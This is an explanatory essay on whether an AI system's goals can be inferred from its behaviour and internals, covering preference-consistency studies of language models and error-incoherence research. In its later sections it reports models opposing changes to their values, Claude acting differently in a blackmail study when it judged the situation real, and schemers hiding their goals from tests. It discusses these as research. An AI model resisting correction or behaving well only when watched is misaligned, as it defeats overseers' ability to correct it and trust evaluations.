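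If we already know everything the robot will do, we don't need to choose between these explanations to predict it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to rival theories of gravity that make the same predictions. But it matters which explanation is right once somebody changes the robot. Suppose engineers give it a perfectly rational planner and keep its reward function. If the first explanation was right, the robot goes on caring for the plants. If the second was right, it lets the dry plants die and floods the wet ones. If the third was right, it has no goal to pursue.

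People who make forecasts about superintelligence often start with a present system, hold its goals fixed and imagine it becoming far more capable. To do that, they have to separate its goals from its abilities, and behaviour alone doesn't show how.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The rational and anti-rational explanations of the robot's behaviour are almost equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the anti-rational one, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can express an explanation. Adding two minus signs turns the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, and this takes only a few bits.

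The rule-follower explanation is even simpler, and is close to the shortest possible. Any explanation that fits must be enough to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. If that description takes a million bits, "follow this policy, and all rewards are zero" might take a million and fifty.

For human behaviour, the explanation we would consider sensible is probably longer, because it also has to identify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of what people paid doesn't include the judgement that this effect was a mistake, or how large a mistake it was. Such judgements vary between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of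 the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. They also accept that the result depends on the programming language, as it does when people weigh goals by simplicity.

A superintelligence might be easier to interpret than a person in one respect. If it made very few mistakes, "it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips" could be about as short as any description of its behaviour. But the version with two minus signs, in which it wants the fewest paperclips and always chooses whatever serves that goal worst, would be only slightly longer.

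### Assumptions and evidence from inside

People constantly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If we assume that the greenhouse robot is better than chance at getting what it wants, we can reject the anti-rational explanation.

Researchers often assume that agents are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If watering is worth 2 more than not watering, the robot waters with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. An observer who sees it water 88% of the time can infer the difference of 2. But this method goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. If a man forgets his umbrella every rainy morning, an observer using this method would wrongly conclude that he enjoys getting wet.

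Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a language model for both its probabilities and its decision, then work out which weighting of the possible errors best explains the decision. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 10% acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. This inference assumes that the stated probabilities are the ones that affect the model's decisions.

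We can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and either would explain the call. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were high or when they were low.

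This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The parts of a neural network have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent, as Mini and colleagues did for the parts that represent the cheese in their maze network. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a part might correspond to no human concept, which would make it harder to work out what it represents. Evidence from inside an agent can still distinguish between explanations that its behaviour cannot, because a rule-follower and a planner may do the same things by different steps.

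### Whether a capable agent must have a single goal

An agent might not have one stable goal to find. The usual argument that a very capable agent would have one, or at least act as if it did, is that other agents could otherwise exploit it.

Suppose an agent prefers red paperclips to blue, blue to green, and green to red. It has a red one, and a trader offers swaps for a cent each. The agent pays to exchange red for green, then green for blue, then blue for red. It now has the red paperclip it started with but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they have designed others for agents that depart from expected utility maximization in different ways.

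Tarsney also attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that optimization would penalize and so eliminate sure losses like these, leaving agents that can be represented as expected utility maximizers. Tarsney's own theorems assume expected utility maximization, but he is sceptical of this reason for assuming it and cites criticisms by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

Thornley objects that an agent can avoid sure losses even if it has no preference between some options. An agent might have no preference between a bicycle and a trip to Rome, whether or not the trip comes with 10 euros, but still prefer the trip with the money to the trip without it. It might swap the trip and the money for the bicycle, then the bicycle for the trip alone, losing 10 euros. But it can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. No utility function over these prizes represents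 its preferences, because if the bicycle and the trip had equal utility, the trip with the money would have more utility than the bicycle.

Bales also rejects the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility. As with Bostrom's bookmakers, the agent also loses nothing unless someone offers it the swaps that would exploit it, and training can only penalize losses that occur during it.

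A defender could reply that a utility function can represent the agent's choices if we assign utility to whole histories, because keeping the bicycle after giving up the trip and the money is then a different outcome from simply keeping the bicycle. But any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function of this kind, since we can give a utility of 1 to whatever history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. Even the agent that kept paying for paperclips was maximizing such a function.

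The claim that a superintelligence will maximize some utility function is uninformative unless we restrict what the function can depend on. If it depends only on the number of paperclips, for example, many patterns of behaviour would be inconsistent with maximizing it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems have preferences that fit a restricted function.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

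Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, varying the order of the options.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

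P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers x about 84% of the time.

The largest models produced circular preferences in less than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random. The fitted utilities also predicted answers better for larger models. Larger models valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

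A utility function over histories can be made to fit any behaviour, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each of 500 fixed outcomes a single number, and those numbers could easily have failed to fit the models' choices. They also used the method to calculate how models trade some lives against others, but these results are less secure. They reported that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When someone repeated part of the study with questions that stated what each choice would sacrifice, GPT-4o's preferences between nations became much weaker. Mazeika replied that the new wording described different outcomes, though he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. According to *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, he also wrote that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one for one.

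Later studies have reproduced the consistency but raised doubts about what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas, including religions and public policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9%. The study then tested whether these preferences affected what the models did, and its title reports a "utility-behavior gap".

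*do llms have desires* explains why this is difficult to test. An incentive can improve a model's work only if the model could do better by trying harder, and telling models to give their best effort didn't raise their scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests. It did improve some writing, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, so the experimenters used writing tasks. If a model writes no better when offered an outcome it says it prefers, it may be stating a preference without having the motivation that usually goes with one.

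A single ranking can also predict most of a model's choices without fully explaining them. Suppose a model uses one ranking for half its choices and another for the rest, and the two agree on 90% of pairs. Either ranking would then predict 95% of its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked models to compare every pair of items in four sets, including jokes and people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. Several rankings predicted the answers better than one.

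Models are less consistent when they have to put numbers on someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models make numerical judgements about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This suggests that consistency depends on what researchers ask and how, though it isn't evidence about the models' own values.

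### Systematic errors and random ones

Another approach is to look at how systems fail. An agent with a stable bad goal should fail in the same way repeatedly, while an agent with no stable goal might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. The table applies the paper's formula for coding tasks to three imaginary models. Each model writes a program many times and runs ten tests on it.

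| How the model fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same one of the ten tests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test in 10% of attempts | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails each test in 50% of attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science and general knowledge questions, real programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate.

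Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

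*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an agent pursues a goal coherently. A superintelligence that almost never failed could have an error-incoherence close to 100% if its few errors were random, while a rock's would be zero. Similarly, the model in the second row of the table fails far less often than the one in the third and has lower variance, but its error-incoherence is higher. The critique adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

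In a reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the paper had overstated some of its implications, especially for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what it measured. The paper originally used the term "incoherence", and a later version changed it to "error-incoherence".

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result that longer attempts vary more. A short chain of reasoning might plausibly lead to only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. The questions would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from one about the models.

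The method can also miss schemers. They would avoid errors that revealed their goals, so their remaining errors could be unintentional and look random.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, so their findings need not conflict. Someone with very settled tastes can still make random mistakes in long division. A commenter on the first critique distinguishes how well an agent's parts work together from how much it can achieve. Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, but it is much more powerful. A superintelligence like this could be dangerous without having one overall goal.

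### From present systems to superintelligent ones

It is unclear how far the trends in these experiments would continue. Mazeika and colleagues compared models by their scores on a general knowledge test. Those scores can't exceed 100%, so a superintelligence could be far more capable than the best current model without scoring much higher. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to future changes in their values. If both trends continued, a superintelligence might refuse to seize control but also object to having its values corrected.

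Extrapolation is harder still if a system can tell when researchers are testing it. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude behaved differently when its reasoning treated the situation as real. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and the model then passes 1,000 tests. What we should conclude depends on how many tests such a model would fail to recognize, assuming it would misbehave in each of those:

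| Tests it would fail to recognize | Chance, after 1,000 passes, that it behaves well only in tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 9% |
| None | 10% |

The same perfect record is excellent evidence in the first case and worthless in the last. If more capable systems are better at recognizing tests, passing them will be weaker evidence about those systems' goals, unless researchers also get better at disguising the tests or examining the systems' internal activity.

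There may also be possibilities that nobody has thought of. When Bostrom considered in 2012 how a machine might inherit human motives, his example was a simulated brain, not a network that learns to imitate characters from text. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety monitoring relies on categories people can specify, such as deception and power-seeking. A system could pass every check for those categories and still be dangerous in some other way.

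Probabilities can't easily account for explanations we haven't thought of. If we divide 100% among the ones we have, we give every other explanation a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. We could set aside some probability for "something else", as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did with their category of other goals. But to update that figure, we would need to know how likely our observations would be if "something else" were true, and we can't calculate that for explanations nobody has described.
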